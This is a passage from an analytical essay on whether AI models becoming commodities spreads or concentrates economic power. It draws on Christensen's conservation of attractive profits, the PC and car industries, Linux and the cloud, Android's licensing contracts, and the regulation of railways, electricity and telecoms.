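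In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large companies to dominate the models and newcomers to be limited mainly to applications. Open models that trail the frontier by about three months count against a strong version of that forecast, although OpenAI and Anthropic still collect much of the revenue. The more general point about complementary assets doesn't depend on the forecast. If anything, those assets matter more when anybody can get a good model, because the model no longer sets companies apart.

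Carliss Baldwin, who studies the design of technical systems at Harvard Business School, distinguishes technical bottlenecks from strategic ones, which helps to identify the assets that matter. A technical bottleneck is a component that limits the performance of the whole system. It becomes strategic when one firm has a unique solution and can control access to that solution. If AI companies are short of memory chips but can buy them from twenty competing manufacturers, memory is a technical bottleneck that nobody has much control over. A lone chipmaker in the $10 example controls a strategic bottleneck.

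### The conservation of attractive profits

The best-known version of the idea that profit moves elsewhere is the "law of conservation of attractive profits", from Clayton Christensen, also of Harvard Business School, and Michael Raynor. O'Reilly (2004), in *Open Source Paradigm Shift*, quotes Christensen as saying that when a product becomes a commodity and its profits disappear, the opportunity to earn good profits "will usually emerge at an adjacent stage" of the supply chain.

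Christensen explained his reasoning in a March 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago*. While a product is not yet good enough for its customers, they will pay more for a better one. Improving it means designing all the parts around one another, so most of the profit goes to the company that designs the whole system. But products tend to improve faster than customers can use the improvements. Once the product is more than good enough, customers stop paying extra for performance and care more about getting exactly what they want quickly. Manufacturers then build it from standard parts they can mix and match.

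Every manufacturer can now buy the same parts, so none of them can stay ahead by assembling them cleverly. Profit moves to whatever determines the quality of the result, which is either the parts inside or what somebody builds on top. One of Christensen's examples was Google's search engine, which ran on the free operating system Linux. The search engine was the part that still needed improving, and Linux was easy to adapt to it.

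If any of five AI models can answer a company's customer emails, the company will pay to fix whatever still makes the service slow, unreliable or awkward to use. It might pay for scarce accelerators, or for software that connects a model to customers' records. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, whom Narayanan and Kapur cite, expect profits to go to hardware suppliers and to the firms that put models to work inside organisations.

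Christensen's reasoning applies only once a product is good enough for its customers. In 2026, customers still pay a premium for the newest models, which suggests that older models are not good enough for everything customers want to do. By his account, profit should stay with the best models for now and move away from the tiers where customers no longer notice improvements.

In one of O'Reilly's examples, an essential product earned little while a business that depended on it earned a great deal. Computers on the internet find one another through the Domain Name System, which converts names into numerical addresses and runs on a free program called BIND. O'Reilly considered BIND probably the most critical program on the internet, but its maintainer had lived for two decades on donations and consulting fees. Registering the names became a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year,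 and Network Solutions had a virtual monopoly on it. The case fits the law, but what Christensen described only partly explains it. Network Solutions owed its position to government contracts, awarded before anyone realised how valuable the business would be.

### Why a company gives models away

A company can also bring about such a shift on purpose. In *Strategy Letter V*, Spolsky (2002) starts with complements, products that people usually buy together. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people need hotel rooms there, and hotels can charge more. Spolsky concludes that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern thinks a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian probably influenced Spolsky.

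In the $10 example, suppose there is only one chipmaker and one model maker, and they have agreed to split the $7 equally. If the chipmaker can fill the market with free models that are just as good, it keeps the whole $7, an extra $3.50 per task. It could then spend almost that much per task developing models to give away and still earn more than before.

Nvidia, which sells AI accelerators, appears to be following a strategy of this kind. It spent $6 billion to license technology from the AI company Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers, according to *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open source AI gap* reports that Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Super, released in March, was about as good as Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Nvidia also has a defensive reason to support open models, because Chinese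 ones increasingly run well on other companies' chips, and developers who adopt them may stop buying Nvidia's (*Open-Source Speed Demon*). *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* (Ahmed, 2026) links the company's support for open weights to keeping its chip-programming software, CUDA, relevant.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and other technology leaders warned that restricting open models could concentrate power among a few closed providers, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). The newspaper also notes that cheaper open models could send more AI revenue to hardware. Huang may be right about the closed providers, but Nvidia stands to benefit if some of their power moves to chipmakers.

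Azoulay and colleagues saw a similar irony in that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave models away to weaken its rivals, improve its other products or attract talented researchers. They had Meta in mind, and admitted that one company's benevolence would ordinarily be unreliable. Meta has since released one strong open model while keeping a more advanced one to itself. If open weights depend on companies like these, competition among models depends partly on a company having a strong position in another layer, and may end when that company's interests change. Konwinski's research commons would avoid this dependence, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest labs.

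However, it is risky to infer a company's strategy from what it gives away. Spolsky explains Netscape's free web browser as a way to sell more server software, but admits that Netscape's managers may not have known what they were doing. He also notes that office workers found it hard to switch from Microsoft Office, even to free software. A company can give away a model without making it a good substitute for the one customers already use.

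### Profit is not the same as power

Business writers often treat power as a means to profit. Every's *Finding Power*, for example, calls profit "just the prize". The concern here is power itself, which often rises and falls with profit but doesn't have to.

A lone chipmaker that collects the whole $7 has market power, and it has gatekeeping power because it can refuse to supply a country or a company. But it has little control over the answers people get from a model about an election. If there are many model makers with different views, shaping power has dispersed even though the profit has not. The chipmaker could also keep its best chips for its own researchers, and might then develop an exclusive capability.

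Power can also move to a layer that earns very little, as China's control of gallium shows. Christensen's law can't identify such a layer, because it only describes where profits go. Power could therefore disperse in the ways that matter most even if the law is true, or become more concentrated even if it fails.

### A tendency with exceptions

Christensen qualified his theory with "usually", and some of his forecasts were wrong. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* notes that he predicted in 2006 that Apple could not sustain the iPod's success, and in 2007 that the iPhone would probably fail. He expected cheaper devices made from standard parts to become good enough. Stratechery argues that his theory relied too heavily on purchases by businesses, which compare prices and lists of features. Consumers also care about how pleasant a product is to use, and a product can never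 be too pleasant for them.

AI companies have both kinds of customer. A firm choosing a model to sort invoices can measure accuracy and cost, and will probably take the cheapest one that is accurate enough. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may care more about its manner. Narayanan and Kapur mention that OpenAI had to bring back an older model, GPT-4o, after users protested its removal. Chatbots may therefore take longer to become commodities than the models that businesses rent for routine work.

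Apple's success is evidence against Christensen's view of when products become commodities, but it is much weaker evidence about where profit goes once they do. That part of the theory is hard to test because it allows profit to move up the supply chain, down it or into a component, and in a long chain some company near the commodity will nearly always be doing well. Finding such a company afterwards proves little unless its profits rose because the commodity became cheap.

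### When users keep the gain

The law's name is misleading, because profit can disappear entirely. When both layers in the $10 example are competitive, the industry makes no profit and users keep the whole $7. The outcome depends on whether each layer that users need is contestable, meaning that new firms can enter when prices are high.

Even an inferior rival can move most of the gain from a chipmaker to users, even if it never sells a chip. Suppose a second chipmaker appears whose chips cost $4 per task to supply, compared with $2 for the first. The first chipmaker has to cut its price from $9 to just under $4, because otherwise model makers would buy from the newcomer. Its profit falls to almost $2. The task now costs about $5, so users keep about $5 of its value.

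Azoulay and colleagues describe protein structure prediction as a field where the needed assets were easy to obtain. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from a public database, and universities could find enough compute to train such a model. An academic model, RoseTTAFold, soon followed. For AI in general, Azoulay and colleagues propose policies to break up complementary assets or share access to them, but they expect strong political opposition.

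A bottleneck that eventually disappears can still do lasting damage. A profit of $7 on a $2 product gives other firms a strong reason to enter, but if entry takes them ten years, the first company has ten years of profits to spend on influence, acquisitions or research. This is particularly relevant to exclusive capabilities, where even a short lead may be enough to cause such damage.

### What history would have to show

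Earlier technologies can help settle whether commoditization disperses power, provided one looks beyond the price of the commodity. If the argument for dispersal is right, then after a product became interchangeable, its buyers should have kept most of the gain, and no firm in a neighbouring market should have acquired the ability to exclude them or dictate terms. The argument would be strongest if this happened without much help from the state. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan at Princeton, thinks regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecom companies captured so little of the value they created. If he is right, those industries are better evidence for regulation than for commoditization.

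The opposing theory predicts that a neighbouring firm's margins or control grew as the commodity's price fell. The firm's size alone isn't enough evidence, since it might have been just as large anyway. There should be a mechanism, such as customers spending what they saved on the firm's product, or rivals being unable to do without it. A neighbour that became rich would confirm Christensen's law, but the theory defeats the argument about power only if the firm could also use its position to refuse supply, set rules or influence what people did.

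## The computer and car industries: where profit and control went

Business strategists often treat the personal computer (PC) as the model case of profit moving to a neighbouring layer of an industry. *How to Drive Value Your Way* (Jacobides and MacDuffie, 2013) describes how, before the PC, companies such as IBM designed and assembled large computers and supported the technical experts who ran them for big corporations. Control of design and support gave a company control of the industry.

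### How IBM lost control of the PC

IBM launched its PC in 1981. It bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and it published enough of the design for other companies to make programs and add-on parts. Both suppliers could sell the same products to IBM's rivals. The main thing a rival couldn't buy was the BIOS, a small IBM program that starts the machine and lets the operating system communicate with the hardware. Engineers at Compaq wrote a program that did the same job without copying IBM's code, and other companies soon did the same.

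These "clones" ran the same software as IBM's machine, so customers could buy whichever was cheapest. Assembling a PC was so easy that Michael Dell did it in his college dorm room. IBM lost a sale whenever a customer chose a clone, but Microsoft and Intel usually didn't, because the clone also needed an operating system and a processor. Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden explain in *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?* that the two suppliers had taken control of the PC's main technical standards by the late 1980s.

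Jacobides and MacDuffie call IBM's decision to rely on Microsoft and Intel the "outsourcing blunder of the century". The two suppliers benefited when individuals and small businesses began buying computers. According to Jacobides and MacDuffie, these new customers cared most about whether their programs worked together. A word processor crash did them little harm, so IBM's reputation for reliability mattered less to them than it had to corporations.

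PC makers then found it hard to stand out. When HP released a new business notebook in 2005, its main innovation was a light, rugged metal frame. Customers could change brands with their next purchase and keep using the same programs and accessories. New chips and disk drives also lost value quickly, by up to 1% a week according to an estimate by Curry and Kenney (2003), so a company that stored them for a month could lose almost 4% of their value. IBM eventually sold its loss-making PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

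### How the industry's value shifted

Jacobides and Tae (2015), in *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector*, measured this shift using data on American computer companies. They divided the industry into segments, such as software publishers, and added up the stock-market value of the firms in each. A segment's share of value is its total divided by the total for the whole industry. The three main segments had these shares:

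| Segment | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 78% | 82% | 69% | 41% | 29% | 19% |
| Chips and other components | 6% | 6% | 7% | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| Software publishers | 3% | 2% | 12% | 26% | 32% | 25% |

In 1985, four years after IBM launched the PC, computer makers had a larger share than before. Most of the shift came after 1990. Christensen's theory would have looked wrong based on the 1985 figures, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the first few years of the AI market.

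Market value is an imperfect proxy for profit because it depends on what investors expect, and in 2000 they expected far too much of many technology companies. The computer makers' share also fell partly because new kinds of business joined the industry. Internet access and web search companies went from almost no share in 1995 to 14.5% in 2005.

Jacobides and Tae also found that segments gained more when they had a "kingpin", a firm with a much higher market value than its competitors and an unusually large share of the segment's research and development. Neither the concentration of sales, measured by the HHI, nor the amount firms spent on research reliably predicted a segment's gains. Kingpins seemed to benefit their direct competitors too, although the gap between them widened over time.

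These are correlations, and the influence may run both ways, because a segment with a larger share of value also tended to have a more dominant kingpin a year later. Still, the results suggest that a regulator who watched only market shares could miss which segment was about to gain a larger share of value.

In the same data, value became less concentrated among individual firms. The largest computer maker in 1980, almost certainly IBM, had about 49% of the whole industry's market value. In 2005, the largest software publisher and the largest component maker together had about 19%, and no firm had replaced IBM in financial terms.

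### Who earned what on a notebook

Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden examined the HP nc6230 notebook. They started from a report by a company that took the machine apart and estimated the price of its components. To estimate what each supplier earned on the notebook, they then applied the supplier's overall gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells. HP received about $1,189 from distributors for a machine that cost $856 to make.

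| Company | What it sold | Price | Gross profit | Operating margin of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP | The notebook | $1,189 | $333 | 4.0% |
| Intel | Processor, related chips and Wi-Fi | $205 | $122 | 31.1% |
| Microsoft | Windows XP Pro | $100 | $85 | 36.6% |

HP appears to have done best on gross profit, but that measure leaves out the costs of research, marketing and administration. Applying each company's operating margin, which accounts for these costs, to its price gives a profit of about $48 for HP, $64 for Intel and $37 for Microsoft. By this rough estimate, the two suppliers together earned twice as much as HP from products that cost about a quarter as much as the notebook. HP may have earned less than $48, since its overall margin includes its very profitable printer business.

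Most of the other suppliers had thin margins. HP's assembly contractors had an average operating margin of 2.4%, and the hard drive's maker had 3.8%. Dedrick and colleagues estimate that Microsoft and Intel's combined gross profit was 20% of the notebook's wholesale price, although their component figures add up to 17%. Either way, unlike the lone chipmaker in the $10 example, the two companies did not collect everything. Their power was greatest over the PC's design.

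More than 90% of PCs ran Windows and about 80% had Intel processors, while no PC maker had even 20% of the market. Windows' share implies an HHI of at least 8,100 for operating systems, while the HHI for PC makers was at most 2,000. Microsoft and Intel decided when the industry would adopt major changes such as 64-bit processors. HP could not refuse these changes without selling computers that didn't run its customers' software.

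Ordinary users did far better than PC makers. Millions of people got their own computers and could write, calculate and program without booking time on a company's machine. Any firm could make software or accessories for PCs, and the enormous choice was much of what made them useful. However, Dedrick and colleagues think Microsoft's and Intel's high prices helped keep notebooks out of reach for most of the world's consumers.

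The PC therefore gave many more people the ability to compute, but two firms ended up as gatekeepers of the standard. Their power was less intrusive than similar power over AI might be. Microsoft could decide which programs came with Windows, but it had little influence over the arguments people made in their documents. An AI model that drafts those documents could influence the arguments too.

### Why Apple and the carmakers kept control

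A lead company that buys from the same suppliers can be in a much stronger position. In 2005, Apple earned an estimated $80 on each Video iPod, which it sold wholesale for $224. Its operating margin that year was 11.8%, almost three times HP's, although the two companies spent a similar share of revenue on research. Apple wrote the iPod's software itself and could replace most of its suppliers. PortalPlayer, which made the main chip, depended on iPods for 93% of its sales. When Apple began to design iPods without that chip in 2006, PortalPlayer struggled, and Nvidia bought it.

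The car industry is the larger counterexample. Carmakers buy parts that account for as much as 75% of a car's cost, and they compete fiercely with one another. Yet Jacobides and MacDuffie found that carmakers kept a fairly constant share of their industry's total market value through good times and bad. In *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs* (2015), Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae put that share at 70% to just over 80% between 1984 and 2004. Over the same years, computer makers lost most of their share of the computer industry's market value.

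Carmakers nearly gave up this position on purpose. In the 1990s, American and European companies were struggling to match Toyota's efficiency, and financial analysts complained about their low returns. Many managers wanted to copy the fast-growing computer industry by having large suppliers design and build complete modules, such as an instrument panel, which the carmaker would put together. GM turned its parts division into a separate company, Delphi, in 1999, and Ford did the same with Visteon a year later. Ford's chief executive said the carmaker would become a "consumer services company", and it bought insurance and repair businesses.

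The theories of Christensen and Baldwin influenced these plans. A researcher who visited one of the three big American carmakers in 2000 learned that its product engineers had to read Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* and a book by Baldwin and Kim Clark. Baldwin later said that she and her colleagues had worried more about suppliers becoming too powerful, as Intel had, than about whether their framework fit the car industry.

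The plans soon ran into trouble. Ford's purchasing managers feared becoming dependent on a supplier with poor quality, while engineers at Fiat worried that suppliers would keep their best ideas for other customers. Fiat abandoned the strategy by 2001, and Ford quietly disbanded its modularity task force in 2003. Both still bought most of their parts from suppliers but kept control of the design. They had time to change their minds because a car model lasted four to six years. Computer makers also tried to undo the division of their industry but failed.

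Jacobides and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. The most important is probably that carmakers refused to adopt common standards, even though suppliers repeatedly proposed standard parts. A dashboard designed for a Ford does not fit a Fiat, so a supplier that wanted Ford's business had to invest in designs and equipment it couldn't use for other carmakers. Ford could then threaten to switch to a competitor. Intel, by contrast, could sell the same processor to every PC maker.

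Carmakers also made sure they could replace their suppliers. They generally insisted on at least two sources for each component. Toyota made some of the electronics for its Prius hybrid itself, partly so it could judge proposals from its longtime supplier Denso and keep Denso from becoming indispensable.

Legal responsibility also helped carmakers keep control, even though it was expensive. When a car's brakes fail, the injured driver generally sues the carmaker, and regulators expect the carmaker to recall the model. The carmaker therefore has a good reason to approve every part and insist on its own specifications. A PC that crashes rarely hurts anybody, so PC makers had no such reason to supervise Microsoft. Carmakers also controlled their dealers and their brands. Few car buyers could name the company that made the brakes, while many PC buyers looked for an "Intel Inside" sticker.

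This history shows that outsourcing does not have to move profit to suppliers. It is weaker evidence against Christensen's law, because cars never became commodities. Carmakers prevented the standardisation that would have made one assembler as good as another. A stable share of value also does not mean high profits, since carmakers' returns on assets were consistently lower than those in most other industries.

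Carmakers also kept their gatekeeping power. They could turn away a supplier, but no single carmaker could keep people from buying a car. Drivers could choose among many brands, although they never gained the PC owner's freedom to combine parts from different companies. Newcomers struggled to become major carmakers. In 2013, Jacobides and MacDuffie wrote that the last to succeed was Hyundai, more than 40 years earlier.

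Electric cars have tested the pattern again, since a battery supplier might have become the industry's Intel. MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024), in *Revisiting Disruption*, argue that this hasn't happened and that established carmakers have absorbed much of the new technology through acquisitions, alliances and new suppliers. However, their interviewees were overwhelmingly American and European, and the paper has little or no direct evidence from companies in China, where many of the strongest challengers are.

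An AI lab that only sends text back to a customer's software is much like a PC maker, because the customer can send the next request to a rival. If the lab runs a complete medical service, takes responsibility for mistakes and gets regulators' approval, it looks more like a carmaker. It could use interchangeable models from other developers as parts and still keep its customers.

### Linux and the cloud

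Linux is a free operating system that anyone may run, change and share. The Finnish programmer Linus Torvalds released the first version in 1991. During the 1990s and 2000s, Linux and other open programs, such as the Apache web server, became standard on the computers that run websites. A start-up no longer had to pay for an operating system, but it still needed machines, network connections and people to look after them.

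In 2006, Amazon began renting out servers that a customer could start within minutes and pay for by the hour. Microsoft and Google built similar businesses, and the three now dominate the cloud market. They can use Linux on millions of machines without paying a licence fee. The Linux licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes, but a company that modifies Linux for its own servers and rents them out doesn't have to.

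Free software alone cannot explain why so few companies came to dominate the cloud market, because it was just as free for their smaller rivals. Large providers had other advantages, including the billions of dollars needed to build data centres around the world and the ability to spread engineering costs over many customers. Microsoft also became one of the leaders, even though it sold its own operating system. The cloud market might have become just as concentrated without Linux, but free software did not prevent concentration in the layer beneath it.

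Some of the gain moved from the makers of open software to cloud companies. Elastic developed a popular search program, Elasticsearch, and published it under a licence that let Amazon sell it as a cloud service. In 2021, Elastic changed the licence to stop this. Amazon took the last version with the old licence and developed it into a rival program, OpenSearch. Elastic could not withdraw what it had already released, which protected Amazon as well as the program's users.

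A cloud provider can refuse to host a company's website, even though nobody can refuse the company permission to use Linux. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying it had failed to deal with threats of violence. Parler could still use free software, but it had to find another host and was offline for about a month.

Individual programmers gained a great deal. A student with an old laptop can install the same operating system that the largest companies use, study how it works and change it. The same student can rent a powerful server for an afternoon, which was almost impossible when companies had to buy their own machines. People who don't program benefit mainly through cheaper and more varied online services, but they have no more say than before in how those services work.

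### Android: free code and restrictive contracts

Android, Google's phone operating system, is built on Linux, and Google publishes the code for most of the basic system for free. A phone maker can copy and modify this code without asking Google. But most customers outside China expect a phone to have the Play Store, Google's app store, which is not part of the free code.

Google used this to set terms. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds of contract:

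- A manufacturer could license the Play Store only if it also installed Google Search and the Chrome browser.
- To install the Play Store and Google Search, it had to promise not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- Google shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and mobile networks that agreed not to install a rival search service on a specified range of devices.

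The second kind did the most to undermine the freedom to copy. Suppose a manufacturer sells 50 models with the Play Store and wants to try its own version of Android on one more. The code for the new phone costs nothing, but selling it would put the Play Store licence for the other 50 at risk. A small company with no existing phones wouldn't face that risk, but it would have trouble attracting customers without Google's apps.

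In 2018, the European Commission concluded that Google had used these contracts to protect its dominance in search. It fined Google €4.34 billion and gave the company 90 days to end the conduct or face further penalties (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2018). In 2022, the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but rejected the part about revenue sharing across a range of devices and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026.

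The Court of Justice accepted that people tend to stay with the apps already on their phones. Google had argued that people chose its services for their quality, but the judges found it had not shown that quality and preference alone explained what users did. They also held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. The ruling is strong evidence that the contracts could restrict competition, but it contains no estimate of how much they did.

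Google made its profit from search advertising, so a free operating system was worth its cost if it brought more people to Google Search. This is Spolsky's strategy of making a complement cheap, and Google used contracts to keep the benefit from going to a rival search engine. Manufacturers saved the cost of developing an operating system and in some cases received a share of the revenue, but they competed with many others selling similar phones.

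Google's gatekeeping power came from the Play Store and survived the free release of Android's code. The contracts also gave Google some shaping power, because a search engine influences which information people see first, and many people never change their phone's default. But users gained a great deal of ability. Android let many manufacturers sell cheap smartphones, which gave people who had never owned a PC a computer with internet access. Users could also install another browser or search engine.

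The developer of an open-weight AI model could copy Google's approach only if it controlled something else its users needed. A hospital that already runs its own copy of the model may need nothing more from the developer, which would then have little leverage over it. But if a phone maker also wanted the developer's app store and search engine, the developer could give it the model for free and still withhold the other two unless it agreed not to offer a rival's assistant.

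## Other technologies: where power dispersed, was regulated or regrouped

Training and running frontier models takes so much capital that AI companies resemble railways more than makers of phone software. Narayanan and Kapur reviewed six capital-heavy industries: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the companies that built the capacity kept little of the value it created. Competition, regulation and falling prices cut their margins, and many went bankrupt. Airlines typically earn a net margin of 2 to 4%, often less than their capital costs them, even though air travel has helped businesses of all kinds.

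Cloud computing and leading-edge chipmaking are exceptions because they require heavy capital investment but still earn high margins. Cloud companies make leaving expensive by charging customers to move their data out and committing them to minimum spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips, has almost no competitors. Narayanan and Kapur conclude that a capital-heavy business can keep high margins only if it has few rivals or if its customers find it as hard to switch suppliers as business software customers do.

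The review is about profit rather than power, and a bankrupt railway may still have power over a farmer who has no other way to get wheat to market. There is enough historical evidence on railways, electricity and telecoms to look at control as well.

### Railways

In Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s, private investors lost a great deal of money building a large part of the national network. At the peak, they were spending more than twice as much on railways as the country spent on its military, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had once traded at £120 but were down to £20 by the end of 1849. Odlyzko argues that trustworthy figures available at the time showed traffic would be too low to produce the profits investors expected. Companies kept building anyway, because a small return on a finished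 line was better than nothing, so the public still got the railways.

American railways also struggled with high fixed costs. A railway has to pay for its land and track however little it carries, so it will take freight for barely more than the cost of running the train rather than leave wagons empty. Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* describes the "rate wars" of the 1870s, when competing lines undercut one another until they could no longer cover their debts. The railways tried to end the rate wars by forming pools, agreements to share the traffic. But every member could gain by cheating, and courts tended to strike the agreements down.

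Towns with only one railroad line did not benefit from these wars. Before 1887, rates between major cities were close to competitive levels, while rates for shorter trips to and from smaller places were at or near monopoly levels, according to *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987). A farmer could pay more to send grain part of the way than a merchant paid to send it the whole way along the same track.

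Competition also helped large customers more than small ones. Standard Oil refined most of the country's oil and could move its business from one railway to another. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that it held a railway cartel together by shifting its shipments so that each railway kept its agreed share of the traffic. In return, the railways charged other refiners more, which drove competitors to sell out to Standard and kept new ones from starting. Whenever the cartel broke down, Standard lost its power over prices. If AI labs similarly charged their largest customers less than others, those customers could become more powerful even as models got cheaper.

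The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to publish their rates and keep them "reasonable and just". It banned pools and special rebates. It also barred railways from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, if the circumstances were similar. According to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, the law was not very effective in practice. In 1897, the Supreme Court took away much of the enforcing commission's power. Congress strengthened the ban on rebates in 1903 and let the commission set maximum rates in 1906. In 1920, Congress added minimum rates, which protected railways from price competition with one another.

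Historians have traditionally seen the 1887 law as protecting customers from monopolies, but revisionists such as Gabriel Kolko argue that it helped the railways maintain their cartels. Gilligan and colleagues think both views are partly right, because the rule on short trips linked their prices to those of longer ones. Suppose a railway charges $10 for a short trip on which it has no competitors and $6 for a longer one on which it has several. It could comply by charging $8 for both. The short-distance customer would save $2, the long-distance customer would pay $2 more, and the railway might earn more overall if it had enough long-distance traffic. Share prices from the period suggest that both short-distance shippers and some railways did benefit.

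The rules may also have affected where industry developed. In *Escaping the Periphery*, Maggor (2024) treats rate regulation as industrial policy. Buck cites his work as evidence that the regulation spread development more widely across the country and helped some regions move from exporting raw materials to manufacturing.

By the late 1970s, trucks had taken much of the railways' business, and bankrupt companies ran more than a fifth of the track. Congress largely deregulated the industry in 1980. Railways could now negotiate private contracts, abandon unprofitable routes and merge more easily. *Freight Railroads*, a 2006 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that rates generally fell from 1985 to 2000 and then rose slightly until 2004, but that concern remained about "captive" shippers with no alternative. Prater, Sparger and O'Neil found in *Railroad Concentration, Market Shares, and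 Rates* that the industry's inflation-adjusted costs fell by more than half, and that customers received most of the savings for much of the period.

The number of large railways fell from 40 in 1980 to six. Two of them now carry nearly all rail freight in the eastern United States, and another two carry nearly all of it in the west. Between 2010 and 2023, the large railways earned $344 billion in net income, which Buck attributes to the market power that deregulation allowed them to build. A study commissioned by the railways' regulator instead blamed the rate increases after 2004 on fuel prices and other costs, although it came out before most of the profits Buck describes (Progressive Railroading (2010), in *Updated STB study*). In August 2026, regulators were preparing to review an $85 billion merger of Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, which workers, shippers and rival companies oppose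 (Baratta (2026), in *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger*).

### Electricity

Many early factories ran their own generators. Large power stations could produce electricity more cheaply, but running several companies' competing wires down the same street made little sense. Samuel Insull, who built a utility empire from Chicago, lobbied for regulated local monopolies because he thought they would make expensive plants easier to finance. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* describes the result as a settlement among governments, companies and reformers. Each utility got a territory to itself, and a state commission controlled its prices. Wiseman and McHale (2026) identify the main principles of American electricity law as just and reasonable rates, equal treatment of customers and an obligation to serve them.

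Commissions usually work out a utility's permitted revenue from its costs:

R = C + r × B

where R is the revenue it may collect in a year, C is its operating costs (including wear on its equipment), B is the value of its plant and r is the return the commission allows on that plant. If a utility has $1 billion of plant, $200 million in costs and a permitted return of 8%, it may collect $280 million. If it sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 7 cents. A factory owner who finds a way to make twice as much from each kilowatt-hour keeps the extra money.

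Factory owners found many such improvements. In a steam-powered factory, belts carried power from one central engine to all the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. With electric motors, managers could arrange the machines to suit the work, and eventually build assembly lines. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* uses this history to show how a customer could gain a great deal from a monopoly's product. But investors lost more than $2 billion when Insull's empire collapsed in 1932, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the remaining utility combinations.

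The pricing formula also rewards a utility for building more than its customers need, because the utility earns a return on every approved dollar it invests in plant. But Phenomenal World (2026) credits the same incentive with lowering prices in the 1950s and 1960s, because guaranteed profits encouraged utilities to build ahead of demand.

Regulated utilities still left many Americans without electricity. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten city homes had electricity, but only about one in ten farms did. Private utilities saw little profit in running long lines to a few scattered customers. The federal government lent money to farmers' cooperatives, which built and owned the lines. These farmers needed a new supplier because regulating the existing utilities would not have brought electricity to places those utilities had never served.

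### Telecoms

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies laid far more long-distance fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Narayanan and Kapur say capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. To grow that much, capacity would have had to double about every five months, so the figure presumably describes what the cables could have carried with the best equipment. Prices crashed, and telecom companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. WorldCom, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

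Buried cable stays useful for decades, so the companies that bought the failed networks could keep selling capacity on them. Start-ups used this capacity to offer video, software and shopping over the internet. Kshirsagar notes that a start-up paid the same rates as an established business and owed the carrier no share of its sales. Carriers also had little idea which services were succeeding and were poorly placed to build competing ones.

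The glut was in the cables between cities, but connections to homes were still scarce, and many households could choose only between a phone company and a cable company. In 2005, Madison River, a phone company in North Carolina, blocked customers from using a rival's internet phone service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made it stop and pay $15,000. In 2015, the FCC adopted strong rules on net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic alike. It repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal court struck them down in January 2025.

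Carriers tried hard to become more than "dumb pipes", as Narayanan and Kapur put it, but much of the value went to companies such as Google and Facebook that used the networks. Those companies decided which posts and search results people saw first, a kind of power that no cable owner had. Cheap fibre weakened the long-distance carriers but helped these new gatekeepers grow.

### Competition or regulation

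Kshirsagar, who thinks regulation mattered more than competition, points out that customers gained even after these industries consolidated. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage, yet farmers still kept the benefits of better access to markets, such as specialising in the crops that grew best on their land. He gives three reasons. Regulators limited prices. The owners couldn't see which customers were using the network most profitably. They would also have found it hard to enter their customers' businesses, because running a railway takes different skills from farming.

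The timing suggests that competition and regulation protected different people. British railway investors lost their money in the 1840s, and American railways fought their worst rate wars in the 1870s, before the federal rules of 1887, which Kshirsagar himself says only became effective nearly two decades later. Regulation therefore can't explain those early losses. But competition didn't help farmers served by only one railway or households served by only one set of wires, who were protected mainly by law. The railways' recovery after 1980 fits Kshirsagar's view, although mergers accompanied deregulation, so it is hard to separate their effects.

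The law also had to keep some businesses separate. In Pennsylvania, several railways owned coal mines whose output they carried, which gave them a reason to mistreat independent mines. In 1906, Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

None of Kshirsagar's constraints applies firmly to a company that sells access to a closed AI model. No regulator caps its prices. It may be able to learn from usage which applications are succeeding, and can build its own versions. A customer who runs an open-weight model privately avoids this monitoring, and Kshirsagar considers open models the main hope for spreading AI's benefits widely.

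However, AI may need less regulation than railways did. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects the common argument that AI will end up with a single seller because models, like railways, are expensive to build and cheap to use. As long as several labs serve customers everywhere, competition could protect a small company much as it protected merchants in Chicago. The company would be in the farmer's position only if the other models were not good enough for its work.

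### Printing

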